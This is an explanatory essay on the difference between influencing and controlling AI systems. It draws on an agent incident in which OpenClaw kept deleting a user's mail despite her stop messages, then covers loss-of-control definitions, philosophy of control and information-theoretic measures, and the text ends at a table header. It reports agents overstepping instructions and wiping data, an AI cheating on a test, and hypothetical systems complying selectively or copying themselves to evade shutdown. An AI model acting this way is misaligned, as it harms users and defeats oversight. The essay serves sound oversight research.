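# Influence without control: how to tell whether an AI system or organisation that still acts can still be steered

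## What is the difference between a system that still acts and one that can still be steered?

In AI safety and governance, control is a relation between an AI system and its overseer, the person, group or institution whose job is to direct it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1948 described control as the use of communication and feedback to regulate a system towards a goal. Control has become a practical problem for AI with the arrival of agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. An agent can keep working after the person who started it has lost the means to redirect it.

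Whether a system still acts and whether someone can still steer it are separate questions. The answers are usually the same, which is probably why everyday language hardly distinguishes them. For a few minutes in February 2026, though, a system kept acting in an email inbox while nobody could steer it.

### The inbox incident

Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, had been trying out OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on a Mac mini. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reported that it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Yue then used it on her real inbox. By her own account, which Willison (2026) reproduced with her screenshot on his weblog, she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was far bigger, and its size triggered compaction,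 in which the software replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary because the whole conversation no longer fits in the language model's input. The summary left out her instruction.

The agent began to trash mail. At 6:00 PM Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent continued to issue commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini. In a later message to the agent, quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she wrote that she could not get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host". The host is the computer the agent runs on, and killing a process means having the operating system end a program, whatever it is doing at the time.

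The agent replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This reply is poor evidence about the cause, because Yue's message had just restated the instruction and language models readily agree with what a user has written. The extent of the damage is also unclear. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, The Daily Star reports that it trashed and archived hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. All three accounts rely on what Yue posted.

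Her messages probably failed because of how the program's code recognises stop commands. OpenClaw checks whether a chat message is a stop command and, if it is, aborts the run without waiting for the language model to interpret it. Before the developers changed this check in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the whole message had to be "/stop" or one of six words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit, interrupt). None of Yue's four messages matches. This explanation is an inference, because it is unknown which version she was running, but if her copy contained that check, sending only the word "stop" from her phone would probably have ended the run. OpenClaw (2026) released a longer list on 25 February, two days after her post. It includes "stop openclaw", "stop don't do anything" and, according to OpenClaw's release notes, "do not do that".

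### Effects, influence and control

Two arrows matter in this story. One runs from the agent to the inbox and the other from Yue to the agent.

The *system's effects* are what it changes in the world, whether or not anyone directs it. At 6:03 these were considerable.

An overseer has *causal influence* on a system if changing what the overseer does would change what the system does, in any direction. To judge whether Yue had any through her phone, we compare what the agent did with what it would have done if she had sent nothing. As far as the screenshot shows, the two are the same.

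*Control* is influence that the overseer can use to get the outcome she wants. If Yue's messages had only made the agent delete faster, she would have had influence but no control.

When Yue killed the processes, she made an *intervention*, meaning she set a variable (whether the program runs) from outside. Until then she could only watch its value. The stop is evidence about her control only because she acted. If she had stayed on the sofa, the agent would at some point have run out of old mail and stopped, and her phone's screen would have looked much the same.

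People who direct a system over time do so in a *control loop*. They observe the system, decide what to change, act on it and observe again. Chin and colleagues divide the loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and treat a failure in any of the three as a way of losing control. Yue could sense, because the commands scrolled past on her phone, and she decided within a minute or so, but her intervention had no effect. This kind of failure is fairly unusual because the overseer knows about it at once, whereas an overseer with a broken sensor may believe for months that all is well.

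The phrase "loss of causal influence" can refer to either of the two arrows, and the two meanings are nearly opposite. The system may lose its influence on the world because it crashes, its permissions expire, or people no longer act on its output. Or the overseer may lose influence on the system while it remains as active as ever. Yue lost her influence on the agent at about 6:00 and ended the episode by removing the agent's influence on her mail. If a useful system has stopped having effects, it probably needs repair, but if its overseer can no longer affect it, its effects may need to be stopped as soon as possible.

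Since acting and being steerable can vary separately, there are four cases. Central heating supplies an everyday example of each.

| Case | Central heating | The OpenClaw agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acts, steerable | The radiators are hot, and they cool when someone turns the thermostat down | It is trashing mail, and Yue is at the Mac mini's keyboard |
| Acts, not steerable | The radiators are hot because a valve has jammed open, and the thermostat makes no difference | It is trashing mail, and Yue has only her phone and ordinary English |
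| Idle, steerable | It is July and the boiler is off, but it would light if someone turned the thermostat up | It is waiting for its next task |
| Idle, not steerable | The boiler is dead, and the thermostat makes no difference | Yue has killed its processes and gone out with her phone |

An idle system that nobody can steer is harmless only as long as it cannot start by itself. A boiler with a broken thermostat and a working frost timer can still start by itself, although on a mild day nobody in the house could tell it from a dead boiler.

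### A capacity, and always somebody's

A system can be controllable while nobody is controlling it, like the boiler in July. *Controllability* is whether control is available, used or not, and overseers usually leave most of it unused. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is close to controllability in this sense, though they also insist that being in control is an active state in which somebody is doing something.

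Because controllability is a capacity, good behaviour is weak evidence for it. The agent did what Yue wanted on the test inbox for weeks. Nothing in her account suggests that she had to halt it mid-run during that time, so as far as anyone knows, the capacity she later needed had never been tested. Chin and colleagues exclude from control any goal that is a foregone conclusion. Their example is the sunrise, which happens every day as people wish, though nobody controls it. Likewise, if an agent's goals merely happen to suit its overseer, its good behaviour doesn't show that the overseer can steer it. Finding out requires trying to steer it or examining how it works. In Yue's case, the second was possible because the list of six stop words was in public code.

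Calling a system controllable is also incomplete unless we specify an overseer, an outcome, a time span and a set of means. The heating and agent examples only make sense with all four specified. The first two rows of the table can describe the same agent at the same time.

Of the two means of stopping the agent, the chat channel failed and the process-level channel worked. A chat message that is not on the stop list is just more text for the language model, which may or may not act on it, whereas a command to end a process goes to the operating system and does not depend on the model. Knowledge is also one of the means. If the inference about the stop words is right, Yue could have stopped the agent from the chat for three minutes but did not know the word that would do it. An overseer can only use the means she knows about. So although this could also be described as a controllable system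 with an uninformed overseer, for the purpose of saving the mail the agent was out of her control until she reached the keyboard.

The time span matters as much. Suppose, with invented figures, that the inbox holds 500 old messages and the agent trashes 50 a minute. If Yue needs four minutes to reach the Mac mini, she loses 200 messages and saves 300. If she needs twelve, the last message is gone two minutes before she arrives. The process-level channel works in both cases, because the program ends when she kills it, but it gives her partial control over the outcome she cares about when she is four minutes away and none when she is twelve minutes away.

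Yue could prevent further deletions by killing the processes, but that could not give her what she had asked for, a list of suggestions that waits for her approval. The answer also depends on who the overseer is. A colleague to whom Yue had lent her phone could not have stopped the agent unless he knew the stop words, while the company that hosts her mail could presumably have cut off the agent's access without touching the Mac mini. Chin and colleagues similarly write that control is relative to who has it and at what level, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. Yue, for example, lost control over how the agent sorted her mail but could still shut it down.

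### What the official definitions define

Governments and expert bodies have defined loss of control in several ways. Chin and colleagues complain that this literature seldom defines control before discussing its loss, and that it fails to distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to bring about what people want. Their criticism applies fairly well to the two most influential texts, though the two have different faults.

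The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and in which getting control back would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". The first condition concerns control, and the second concerns controllability over a longer period. A system that has stopped doing anything would not qualify, because it must still "operate". Nor would a stolen model that thieves run for their own ends, because it is outside its developer's control but still under theirs. The inbox incident falls far short of the definition, since Yue regained control by walking a short distance, and the report expressly distinguishes such present-day misbehaviour from these scenarios. The report also limits this discussion to *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. Elsewhere, it partly covers *passive* loss of control,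 which is over-reliance on AI for decisions and important social functions.

The definition's weak point is that "outside of control" covers both systems that nobody can affect and systems that people affect strongly without getting the results they want, and these need different responses. The report also describes cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible as "particularly severe", which shifts the focus from how hard it is to regain control to how much harm the system does. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts the definition as a basis for emergency planning, goes further and interprets it as limiting loss of control to catastrophic and existential risks, although the defining sentence doesn't mention harm.

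The 2026 edition changes the wording about regaining control. The 2025 edition had "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) retains that phrase. The older wording is partly about knowledge. Yue could probably have regained control from her phone with a single word, but that was far from clear to her. The new wording is about cost, which is easier to plan around, although a recovery that would ruin a start-up may be affordable for a state.

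The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, instead addresses risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). This wording is almost purely about controllability, because it concerns whether humans can reliably steer a model, whether or not they do. It sets no condition on how long the ability is lost or how hard it would be to recover.

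The "or" in the Code's definition is ambiguous. It could mean that humans have lost control only when they can no longer do any of the three things (direct, modify or shut down a model), or that losing any one of these abilities is enough. Yue could not reliably direct her agent by phone but could shut it down at the keyboard, so the incident is a loss of control only on the second, looser reading. Directing, modifying and shutting down a model are different outcomes that require different means, and the Code does not separate them. The definition is also about a *model*, while the failures in the inbox incident probably lay in the software around the model, in the compaction step and the list of stop words.

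Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, take the looser reading in their Loss of Control Playbook. They say that "reliably direct" arguably already covers present-day incidents, such as an AI system cheating to score well on a test, or a coding agent wiping a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report would exclude both, since people easily regained control. They were comparing the Code with the report's 2025 edition, but the new edition excludes such incidents at least as clearly. A developer could therefore report an incident as a loss of control under the Code and truthfully deny that it was one under the report.

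Two further definitions of loss of control are broader. Barrett and colleagues use a method from safety engineering in which a controller keeps a system within set limits, and control is lost once the system is outside them. By that standard, Yue lost control when the first email went without her approval, before she had sent any stop messages. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) defines loss of control as a model departing so far from its authorised limits that an operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes". This definition concerns control over outcomes, so an operator who can switch the machine off, but too late to affect the outcome, has lost control.

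### Three degrees of losing it

Stix and colleagues respond to the disagreement by dividing loss of control into three grades. *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage that is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. The inbox incident is a Deviation, and so is the wiped database unless the losses were enormous. Bounded and Strict roughly match the Safety Report's "extremely costly" and "impossible", but a system could be impossible to recover and still not do the maximal harm that Strict requires.

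The grades are based on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both keeping the AI system from doing more and halting what it has already started. Severity measures the system's effects and persistence largely measures its lack of controllability, so the scheme in principle separates two things that the Safety Report's discussion merges.

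In practice the two axes measure the same thing, because both are scored from a single estimate of economic cost. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control, 12 of them concrete enough for such an estimate. The score on each axis is 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion), which puts the upper limit of Deviation, about $1.4 billion, at 62. The least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71, so the literature they reviewed provides no costed example of a Deviation, the grade into which today's incidents fall.

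Stix and colleagues concede that severity and persistence need not be equal in dollar terms, but defend treating them as equal for the scenarios they plotted, where this may well do little harm. It does more harm at the lower end of the scale. Suppose Yue's lost mail was worth $1,000. The incident would then score 20 for both severity and persistence. A nuisance program that copies itself from computer to computer, does $1,000 of damage in total and resists every attempt to remove it would get the same scores, even though Yue was able to stop her agent from a keyboard in a few minutes and nobody can stop the program.

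## Why is having an effect on a system not the same as controlling it?

Yue's messages made no difference to the agent, so they clearly gave her no control. Other overseers make a large difference to a system and still don't get what they want from it. The philosopher Philip Pettit considered such cases in his 2008 article "Three Conceptions of Democratic Control", where he asked what it would take for a people to control its government. His argument applies to any overseer and any system.

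### Pettit's argument

Causal influence, Pettit argues, counts as influence whatever its effect. Control requires influence that tends towards something fitting the controller's aims.

His examples are cases of strong influence that nobody would call control. A thermostat that switches the boiler on and off at random affects the temperature of a house without controlling it. A counter-suggestible person, who does the opposite of whatever anyone proposes, is easy to affect, but asking him to stay will make him leave. If a government always did the opposite of what the people supported, such as raising taxes when they came to favour a cut, public opinion would shape every budget, but it would be absurd to say that the people controlled the government.

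One could repair the account by requiring intention, so that the people control the government if they intend it to follow a certain course, act on that intention and succeed. This describes Yue at her keyboard well enough, but Pettit thinks it demands too much of a people. Millions of voters rarely form a single intention. They disagree, most of them have no opinion on most laws, and someone who votes or signs a petition usually has no plan for where the electorate should push the state. If control required intention, few peoples could control their governments, however closely those governments followed their wishes.

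Pettit therefore puts a weaker condition between the two. The people's influence must tend to push the government in a direction that suits them, but nobody has to intend the overall push. The customers of a town's bakeries have roughly this kind of control over the bread. They lead the bakers to make what they like by buying it, though none of them is trying to direct the trade.

In the chapter *Democratic control* of *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2012) restates the condition as influence plus direction. The influence must be "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious". In practice, this means that individuals can contest what the government does, citizens are ready to resist it, and lobbies and electoral pressures do not distort the channels through which people influence it. The direction must be one that people, or at least those willing to live on equal terms with others, in fact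 find acceptable.

The book's example is a road junction. As Ingham (2015) recounts it in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, someone who stands in the middle and waves his hands influences the traffic by causing chaos. A police officer controls the traffic by imposing a pattern on it, though the arm movements may be identical. A commentary on Pettit from the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) explains the difference by how drivers respond. However hard a man waves, they will not follow his signals unless they recognise that the signals mean something and that he has the authority to give them.

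Pettit stretches the idea of control further to cover assemblies whose members are drawn by lot. Such an assembly is supposed to indicate what the public wants, as a sample does, rather than respond to it. Pettit counts this as popular control because the people set up the assembly to reflect their wishes. This seems too generous, because nothing the people do after the draw changes what the assembly decides. It is more accurate to say that they controlled the choice of method and then gave up control. Someone who trains an AI system to share her goals and then gives up every means of correcting it is in the same position. She may well get what she wants, but she can do nothing if the training went slightly wrong.

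### Steering a system that does the opposite

Pettit's random thermostat and his counter-suggestible person are less alike than they look. A small sailing boat with a tiller is also counter-suggestible, because it turns right when the sailor pushes the tiller left. Beginners push the tiller towards where they want to go and turn the wrong way, but after an afternoon or so they push it the other way without thinking. An experienced sailor clearly controls her boat, rather than just influencing it.

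An overseer can control a system that reliably does the opposite of what she tells it, because she can ask for the opposite of what she wants. In general, she can control a system if, for each outcome she might aim at, some command reliably produces it and she knows which one. With an obedient system, that command is a request for the outcome itself. The random thermostat has no such commands, so knowing more about it would not help. The person who drives away the counter-suggestible guest lacks only the knowledge that the guest does the opposite of what is asked. Until she learns this, she has a great deal of influence but no control, like the beginner.

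Inverting the command works this well only when there are two options. Suppose a guest choosing from ten dishes refuses whichever one the host recommends and picks at random from the other nine. If the host wants him to have the soup and recommends the lamb, the guest will take the soup only one time in nine. If the host had said nothing and the guest had picked at random, he would have taken the soup one time in ten.

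A guest who responds to what the host *wants* is much harder to steer. Suppose the host is serving fish and meat and wants the guest to have the fish. Knowing the guest's character, the host recommends the meat. The guest knows the host too, so he sees through this and takes the meat. The host could reason one step further and recommend the fish, but the guest can take that step too.

A cleverer scheme won't help the host. Suppose the guest knows how the host chooses his recommendations, including how often he bluffs. On hearing any recommendation, the guest can work out which dish the host more probably wants and take the other one. The host therefore gets his wish at most half the time, or at most one time in ten if there are ten dishes. To do even that well, he has to keep the guest completely uncertain about what he wants, and he could do that just as well by tossing a coin to choose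 his recommendation. He still has a causal influence on the guest, who would have eaten the fish if the host had wanted the meat. But that influence now runs from what the host wants to what the guest chooses, and the host can't redirect it by changing what he says.

The argument assumes that the guest reads the host correctly and is free to choose, so it doesn't apply to a host who serves only fish. Similarly, Yue's command to the operating system worked without anything having to interpret her wishes. It would therefore have worked even on an agent determined to defeat them, unless the agent had anticipated the command and copied itself to another machine.

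An AI system's skill at inferring what people want is not, by itself, evidence about whether they can control it. Ingham (2015), in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, describes an autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank at any time. Fearing for his job, the banker adopts whatever policy he believes the autocrat wants, without waiting for orders. The autocrat may know too little about monetary policy to have any wishes about it. Ingham argues that he still has control as long as the bank would adopt any particular policy if he wanted it, much as a rider has control of a horse that he is letting go where it likes. The banker and the difficult guest both respond to someone else's aims, but guessing those aims better makes the banker more likely to fulfil them and the guest more likely to frustrate them.

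Pettit's condition needs two additions to distinguish control from mere influence in these cases. The overseer must know how the system responds to her, at least in the practical way a sailor knows her tiller. The system must also not adapt in ways that work against her aim. Adaptation itself is not a problem, since the banker adapts constantly.

With these additions, Pettit's verdict on the government still holds, but his verdict on the counter-suggestible person depends on who is dealing with him. One person can use reverse psychology on another, but voters could hardly use it on a government that opposed whatever the polls favoured. Millions of them would have to tell pollsters the opposite of what they thought, and each would need some confidence that the others were doing the same. The government would hear of such a widespread plan and could then respond to it instead of the polls.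 Similarly, a system that inverts its overseer's commands may not be much easier to steer than one that defeats her aims if she can't hide her strategy from it.

### Frustration without hostility

A system can cancel an overseer's efforts even if it isn't hostile to her. In an example from tsvibt's Alignment Forum essay on the concept of control (2022), someone sets the thermostat to 90°F (32°C) and then turns on an air conditioner. The room still gets hot. The more powerful the air conditioner, the harder the furnace works to offset the cooling, so the air conditioner has a considerable influence on the furnace but barely changes the temperature. A person who wants a cooler room should turn down the thermostat, because that changes the furnace's target temperature.

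Ingham finds a stranger case in Pettit's own model of democracy, where public debate gradually produces norms that every citizen accepts and that limit what the government may do. Ingham first objects that this falls short of Pettit's theory, which requires a direction that everyone finds acceptable. A policy may comply with every shared norm and still be unacceptable to everybody, if each citizen rejects it because of a norm that the others do not share. Similarly, a student can accept a university's grading rules without accepting the grade.

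His second complaint is that such a government can respond perversely. For example, a government with two citizens might have to choose among three policies, *x*, *y* and *z*. It likes *z* best, then *x*, then *y*. Both citizens accept a principle of efficiency, which permits all three, and a principle of equal opportunity, which permits only *x* and *y*. The second citizen also believes in a strict meritocracy, which permits only *y*. The shared norms leave *x* and *y*, so the government chooses *x*, and the second citizen is unhappy.

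The second citizen then gives up both meritocracy and equal opportunity and adopts John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. In this example, the principle permits only *x*, which is already the government's policy. But because she has given up equal opportunity, the only norm both citizens still accept is efficiency. Efficiency permits *z*, so her change of mind leads the government to switch from the policy she now wants to *z*.

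This government does what it prefers within the limits set by its citizens' shared norms, and isn't trying to thwart anyone. The citizen who changed her mind could have kept *x* in place by keeping her conversion to herself, which is the political version of pushing the tiller the other way. Ingham then proves that popular control, as Pettit models it, either produces perverse responses of this kind in some circumstances or lets a single citizen's norms fix policy alone. The proof does not show how often perverse responses would occur, and in a real country one citizen's change of mind would rarely alter what everyone accepts. But it does show that people who constrain a system may influence it without moving it in the direction they want.

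### Luck and repeatable success

An overseer can also get exactly the result she intended without having been in control. Philosophers of action call this the problem of deviant causal chains, where a person's intention causes the intended result, but through a series of events that depends on accident.

*The contours of control* (Shepherd, 2013) gives the example of Frankie, a batter whose spasmic swing rarely comes near the ball. After watching a film about believing in oneself, he shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run and swings. The ball lands just beyond the fence. Frankie's intention caused the home run, and the result matches the intention perfectly, but he did not control where the ball went.

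Shepherd separates luck from control by asking what would have happened if things had been slightly different. The pitch might have been one mile an hour faster or an inch higher, or Frankie's muscles might have been a little more tired. A person's degree of control over an outcome is then her success rate across a large and well-chosen set of such circumstances, and Frankie's would be close to zero. In all of these circumstances, the person has the intention and tries to carry it out.

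The success rate depends on how close an attempt must come to count as a success. Shepherd imagines a darts player, Bill, who aims for the bullseye 100 times. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. Shepherd doubts that people refer to anything precise when they say someone has total control.

By this measure, the agent achieved at best a high success rate in a narrow set of circumstances during its weeks on Yue's test inbox. Those circumstances did not include a large inbox or an instruction that had been left out of the summary.

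Pettit's requirement that influence *tend* towards the controller's aims already excludes Frankie, since one lucky hit is not a tendency. Shepherd adds a way to measure the tendency, but the measure is a poor guide to a system that chooses when to comply. Varying the speed of a pitch works as a test because the ball can't choose how to respond. If a system could recognise the hundredth occasion as the one that matters, it could comply in the other 99 and still leave the overseer without control when she needs it.

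### Setting goals and getting them

Chin and colleagues define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them. This definition also requires repeatable success, but it drops the assumption that control has to be control *of* something. In their example, a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook will stay hungry, so he does not get what he wanted from his fields despite his strong influence over them.

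Chin and colleagues list four requirements, which their frequent example of a delivery company can illustrate. The company must be able to set goals and to replace them when they fail. If snow closes a road, it must be free to send the parcels by rail or to give up on delivering them that day. It also needs a working control loop that includes a reasonably accurate model of its drivers and roads. Chin and colleagues take the need for a model from a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby on what makes a good regulator. Pettit's condition omitted this knowledge of the system.

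The company also needs requisite variety, Ashby's term for having enough different responses to deal with whatever the environment does. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A heating system with a boiler big enough for a blizzard will still fail in one if it is set never to run at full power. It would also fail if it measured the temperature only once a year.

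The last requirement is goal alignment. A driver's goals must contribute to the company's goals wherever one affects the other. If he learns the guitar in his free time, that is irrelevant to the company, and he need not care whether the company gains new customers.

These requirements can conflict. Drivers with more freedom can cope with more kinds of trouble, such as a closed road, but they also have more ways to depart from what the company wants. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci describes a control paradox, in which keeping control at a higher level may mean giving some up at a lower level. Similarly, managers who dictate every step of a researcher's work are less likely to get the solution they are paying for.

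Companies mostly direct drivers through incentives and limits, such as a bonus for on-time deliveries. Some social theorists would deny that this is control. Watson and Brezovec, whose 2025 work Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system, never command it, which amounts to saying that social life contains only influence. Chin and colleagues reply that the methods Watson and Brezovec recommend instead, such as observing how a system operates and shaping the conditions around it, are very close to what they themselves mean by control. They also object that without the word we could not distinguish someone who can steer a system towards her goals from someone who cannot. The second objection is stronger, because the waving man and the police officer both perturb the traffic, and a theory of traffic has to distinguish between them.

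### Losing control when no AI gains it

On this definition, people can lose control because of AI without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals swamped with fake submissions. In these cases no program has escaped or resisted anyone, and each may have done just what its user asked. But the courts still face more material than they can check, so they become less able to do their job of reaching sound verdicts.

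Most definitions in the literature would miss this, because they concern control of the AI itself. For example, a definition from Somani and colleagues (2025), quoted by Chin and colleagues, covers "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI". This kind of definition is practical because it identifies what must be constrained, so developers can test whether they can constrain it and regulators can make someone responsible for doing so. Under the much broader goal-based definition, a farmer loses control in a drought, and "AI loss of control" could cover almost any harm in which AI played a part, from an overwhelmed court to a badly planned round of redundancies.

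Much of the disagreement goes away once we say who the overseer is and which outcome is at issue. Each litigant can control his chatbot even though the court does not control its caseload. A safety test of the chatbot would show only that the litigant controls it.

Chin and colleagues go further and argue that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about even without direct control over AI systems. People already do this with the weather. They cannot control it, but they secure their food supply by storing grain and trading with places where it rained. These precautions work because the weather does not respond to them. They may fail against an AI system that worked out what people were trying to protect and acted against each precaution. If people could neither match such a system's abilities nor put what they wanted to protect out of its reach, they would need to control the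 system itself. The claim is therefore plausible for AI systems that do not respond to people's precautions, and much less so for capable ones that work against people's aims.

Another weakness of the definition is that an overseer can satisfy it by lowering its goals. For Chin and colleagues, an entity is in control if it sets only plausible goals and uses systems that can reliably achieve them. Suppose the drivers ignore the company's routes, so the company stops setting them and asks only that the vans be back by nightfall. If the drivers usually manage that, the company appears to be in control again, although it directs them less than before. Chin and colleagues can answer that losing the ability to set goals in some domain is itself a partial loss of control. But control then depends on the range of goals the company *could* set and achieve, which is closer to Ingham's test for the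 autocrat than to a record of goals set and met.

### Is more control always better?

None of these accounts implies that control is good. A slave-owner whose slaves obey him satisfies Pettit's condition, and therefore also satisfies Chin and colleagues' definition for at least some of his goals. Nyholm (2022) objects in *A new control problem?* that writers on AI tend to treat having control as good and losing it as bad, when its value depends on who controls whom or what. Many philosophers regard self-control as good in itself, but control over another adult is usually wrong in itself, most obviously in slavery.

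Nyholm applies both judgements to AI. If a hospital's AI system is an extension of the hospital's own agency, then controlling it is a form of self-control, and losing control of it is a failing, rather like getting drunk and then losing control of one's car. Elon Musk presented the humanoid Tesla Bot as weak enough for a person to overpower and slow enough to outrun. Nyholm sees a dilemma with robots that look and behave more like people than the Tesla Bot does. It may be unsafe not to control them, but complete control over them would represent one person's control over another. He doubts that robots will become persons, so he objects mainly to what such control would symbolise. He advises avoiding the human form unless there is a strong reason for it.

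Nyholm also reports an argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that complete control can be dangerous. A self-driving car that obeyed every spoken order would stop in the middle of a motorway if a passenger told it to. In this section's terms, the passenger would control whether the car moves but might lose control over whether he gets home safely.

Chin and colleagues summarise Vacek's 2023 reply to Nyholm as arguing that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable. There is little reason to want complete control, because a machine that needs its owner to decide every movement saves the owner no work. Control over other people is not always wrong either. Employers have a duty to direct their staff, as teachers do their pupils and heads of research projects their teams.

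This reply weakens the dilemma but does not remove it. It is still unclear whether the owner of a lifelike robot is more like a reasonable employer or a domineering partner, and the comparison with employers only helps if the owner's authority is similarly limited. An employer may insist that work meets a standard but may not dictate an employee's religion. By analogy, the owner of a robot built for emotional support could reasonably insist that it be physically safe and actually comforting, but should not have the authority to order it to hurt someone.

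## Can influence and control be measured separately?

Pettit counts influence as control only if it tends in a direction that suits the controller, so the two are separate in principle. In practice, measuring them takes different data. An engineer can measure an overseer's influence on a system from a record of commands and behaviours, by testing how well the commands predict the behaviours. To measure control, she also needs to know what the overseer wanted each time.

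The usual measures of influence come from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s to analyse communication lines. Applied to oversight, they treat a command as the message sent and the system's behaviour as the message received.

### Influence in bits

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. It is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find out what happened. Suppose a mail agent is equally likely to sort, draft, delete or stop. Two questions are always enough to find out which it did, so the entropy is 2 bits. If the agent sorts 97% of the time and does each of the other things 1% of the time, the entropy is only 0.24 bits, because the guess "sort" is nearly always right. In general, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where Y is the behaviour and p(y) is the probability of each possible behaviour.

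*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. For a command X and a behaviour Y, it is

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about the behaviour that remains for someone who knows the command.

Mutual information between commands and behaviour does not by itself establish influence. Suppose the agent deletes spam without being asked, and the overseer sends "delete" whenever she notices spam arriving. Commands and behaviour will match closely even if her keyboard is unplugged. An evaluator can solve this by intervening on the commands, for example by choosing them at random, so that nothing but influence can explain a close match.

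### Perfect control

*Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) treats a causal link as a wire and defines its strength by what would change if someone cut it. After the cut, the system receives random commands, each as often as before but independent of what the overseer sends. The strength of the link is the distance, in bits, between the patterns of events with the wire intact and with it cut. If an agent obeys all four commands, only four pairs of command and behaviour occur, each a quarter of the time. With the wire cut, all sixteen pairs occur equally often. Each of the original four pairs now occurs a quarter as often as before, so the strength is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

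Usually the behaviour also has other causes, such as what is in the inbox. If Z stands for these and is independent of the command, the strength of the link from X to Y comes to

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z).

This is the mutual information between command and behaviour for someone who already knows Z.

In an appendix headed "Causal influence measures controllability", Janzing and colleagues connect this formula to control. They start from the definition of perfect control in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). For a given value of Z, the overseer has perfect control of Y if her command leaves no variation in Y, and if every state of Y follows from some command. The first condition corresponds to the term H(Y|X,Z), which is the variation that remains once the command is fixed. The second corresponds to H(Y|Z), which grows with the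 range of behaviours that the commands can produce. The formula therefore gives a high score when the overseer can choose from a wide range of behaviours and there is little noise.

The argument assumes that the overseer can see Z. Janzing and colleagues make this explicit in their appendix, where the experimenter observes Z and Y and manipulates X. If she could not observe Z, the formula would still count influence that she had no way of using.

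In an example from Touchette and Lloyd's paper, a controller can either leave a two-position switch alone or flip it. From either starting position, one of these actions is certain to leave the switch on and the other to leave it off, so both conditions for perfect control hold. If she can see the switch, she can make sure it ends up off by flipping it only when it is on. But if she can't see it and doesn't know its position, she will be just as uncertain of it after flipping the switch. Touchette and Lloyd therefore say that a controller can bring a system to any state she likes only if it is both perfectly observable and perfectly controllable.

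### Five agents and four commands

Five versions of the mail agent show how far influence and control can diverge. Each accepts the commands "sort", "draft", "delete" and "stop", and always responds to a command by sorting, drafting, deleting or stopping. The overseer wants each behaviour equally often, and she sends the command named after the one she wants until she learns that a different command works better. Her *hit rate* is the share of commands after which the agent does what she wanted.

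The *obedient* agent does what the command says. Its behaviour has an entropy of 2 bits, and knowing the command removes all of that uncertainty. The mutual information is therefore 2 bits, and the hit rate is 100%.

The *relabelled* agent responds to each of the four commands with the action for a different one. It drafts when told to sort, deletes when told to draft, stops when told to delete and sorts when told to stop. The command still determines the action, so the mutual information is again 2 bits, but the hit rate is 0%. Once the overseer has learned the relabelling, she can send "delete" when she wants the agent to stop, and her hit rate rises to 100%. If she knows that the relabelling is fixed and one-to-one, she needs at most three trial commands to learn it, but one of them may cause the agent to delete her mail.

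The *shifting* agent uses the same circle, but before each command it draws a number from 0 to 3 and moves that many places along. If the shift is hidden from the overseer, every command, including "stop", leads to each behaviour a quarter of the time, so the mutual information is 0 bits and the hit rate is 25%. If she can see the shift before she chooses her command, the formula gives 2 bits, and she can get the behaviour she wants every time.

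The *stop-only* agent obeys "stop" and responds to any other command by picking at random among the other three behaviours. All four behaviours are still equally common overall, so H(Y) is 2 bits. No uncertainty remains after "stop", and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits remain after any other command. Three-quarters of commands are not "stop", so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, and the mutual information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. The agent does what she wants every time she says "stop" and a third of the time otherwise, so the hit rate is 50%.

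The *deaf* agent ignores its commands and picks a behaviour at random. The mutual information is 0 bits and the hit rate is 25%.

| Agent | Influence of the command | Hit rate |
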